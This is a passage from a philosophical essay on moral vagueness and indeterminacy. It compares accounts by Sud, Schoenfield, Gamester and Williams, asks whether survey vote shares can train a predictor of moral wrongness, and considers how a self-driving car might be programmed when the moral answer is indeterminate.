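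On Sud's account, a predictor that captures the concept would have to identify which acts are wrong on every candidate meaning, which are wrong on none, and which fall in between. The vote share is an unreliable guide to these groups. Suppose the candidate meanings set boundaries spread evenly between 20 and 40 seconds, so that a 30-second lapse is wrong on half of them. If each respondent judged by a meaning picked at random, 50% would call the lapse wrong, and the vote share would measure how far the concept's meaning leaves the case open. But if most respondents are nervous parents who favor the stricter meanings, 80% might call it wrong even though the range of candidate meanings is the same.

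Schoenfield thinks that the indeterminacy can lie in moral reality itself. According to Sud, the argument is aimed at people who regard moral properties as fundamental features of the world. They need to explain how "wrong" can be vague when its meaning is so stable, and Schoenfield argues that neither hidden boundaries nor unsettled language can explain this. The remaining possibility is that some claims would have no determinate truth value even in a language with words for exactly the fundamental properties. Sud's theory is meant to block this conclusion. If Schoenfield is right, a predictor could match every vote share and still provide no information about which cases are indeterminate, because people could be unanimous about an indeterminate case or divided about a determinate one.

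Gamester's account is for expressivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe a moral part of reality. On this account, a moral claim is determinately correct if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable person could reach through inquiry. If no stable verdict is available, or if different reasonable people would reach different ones, the question is indeterminate. Gamester argues that once I accept your starting point as reasonable, it would be arbitrary to treat my stable verdict as right and yours as wrong.

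This account best supports the inference from disagreement to indeterminacy, but the size of the split does not matter. A single reasonable dissenter whose verdict is stable makes a question indeterminate, so a lasting split of 99 to 1 counts as much as one of 55 to 45. A question that divides people evenly today is still determinate if they would all eventually settle on the same answer. A predictor of today's vote shares has therefore learned only current opinions. It would come much closer to capturing the concept if it predicted the verdicts people would reach after improving their views by their own standards, but no survey can supply the data to train it to do that. The result also depends on who counts as reasonable, which Gamester leaves open, so someone who dislikes a verdict of "indeterminate" can often avoid it by excluding the dissenters as unreasonable.

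### What to do when there may be nothing to find

Williams shows why it matters whether a case is uncertain or indeterminate. Suppose you think you promised, at a party some time ago, to vote for Mary as party president, and have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. If you can't remember whether you actually promised, you might ask somebody who was there. Suppose instead that you remember every word, but what you said was ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. You know all the facts, and they do not settle whether you promised. Looking for more evidence seems out of place, as does hoping or fearing that the answer will turn out a certain way.

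Some numbers adapted from Williams show what evidence is worth in the first case. Suppose voting for Mary has a value of 1 if you promised and 0 if you didn't, while voting for Fred has a value of 0.8 either way. If you think it equally likely that you did and didn't promise, voting for Mary has an expected value of 0.5, so you should vote for Fred and get 0.8. If a reliable witness can tell you what happened, you can vote for Mary if you promised and for Fred if you didn't, which gives

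½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9

Asking the witness is therefore worth 0.1. If you already remember every word, the witness can add nothing, and asking is worth 0.

Asking is also worth 0 if Williamson is right that there is a fact about whether your words were a promise but nobody can know it. So a reason to stop looking for evidence is not a reason to think that the question has no answer. The two views still differ over how to decide. If there is a hidden fact and you are unsure whether you promised, you can treat it like any other unknown and compare 0.5 with 0.8. If you are instead unsure what is morally valuable, Williams would leave that uncertainty out of the calculation. Voting for Mary then has a value of either 1 or 0, and you cannot tell whether that is more than 0.8. Williams leans toward treating borderline promises as cases of uncertainty about whether you promised, but knows of no compelling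 argument either way. If there is no hidden fact, it is not obvious that the probability of ½ means anything, and Williams examines several rival theories of how to choose.

The car case is more like another of Williams's examples than like the promise. You have a bag of goods to give away and can turn left to a charity for the homeless or right to one for the arts. You may know exactly how much good the bag would do at each, but there may be no fact about how much art is worth one night of shelter. Similarly, everyone can know who will die if the car swerves and who will die if it doesn't, while nothing determines how to weigh two pedestrians against a duty to the passenger. More research into the crash would not settle how to weigh them, and a larger survey would only measure more exactly how people do weigh them.

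Someone has to program the car even if there is no determinate answer about what it ought to do. Dworkin imagines that Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If that question has no answer, the officials can't answer it, but they can ask which statue the public would prefer, or which would do more to encourage the arts. A carmaker could likewise ask which rule pedestrians and passengers would find easiest to predict, or which one most people would accept. An accurate vote share is the evidence it needs for the last question, even if it is no evidence of what the car ought to do.
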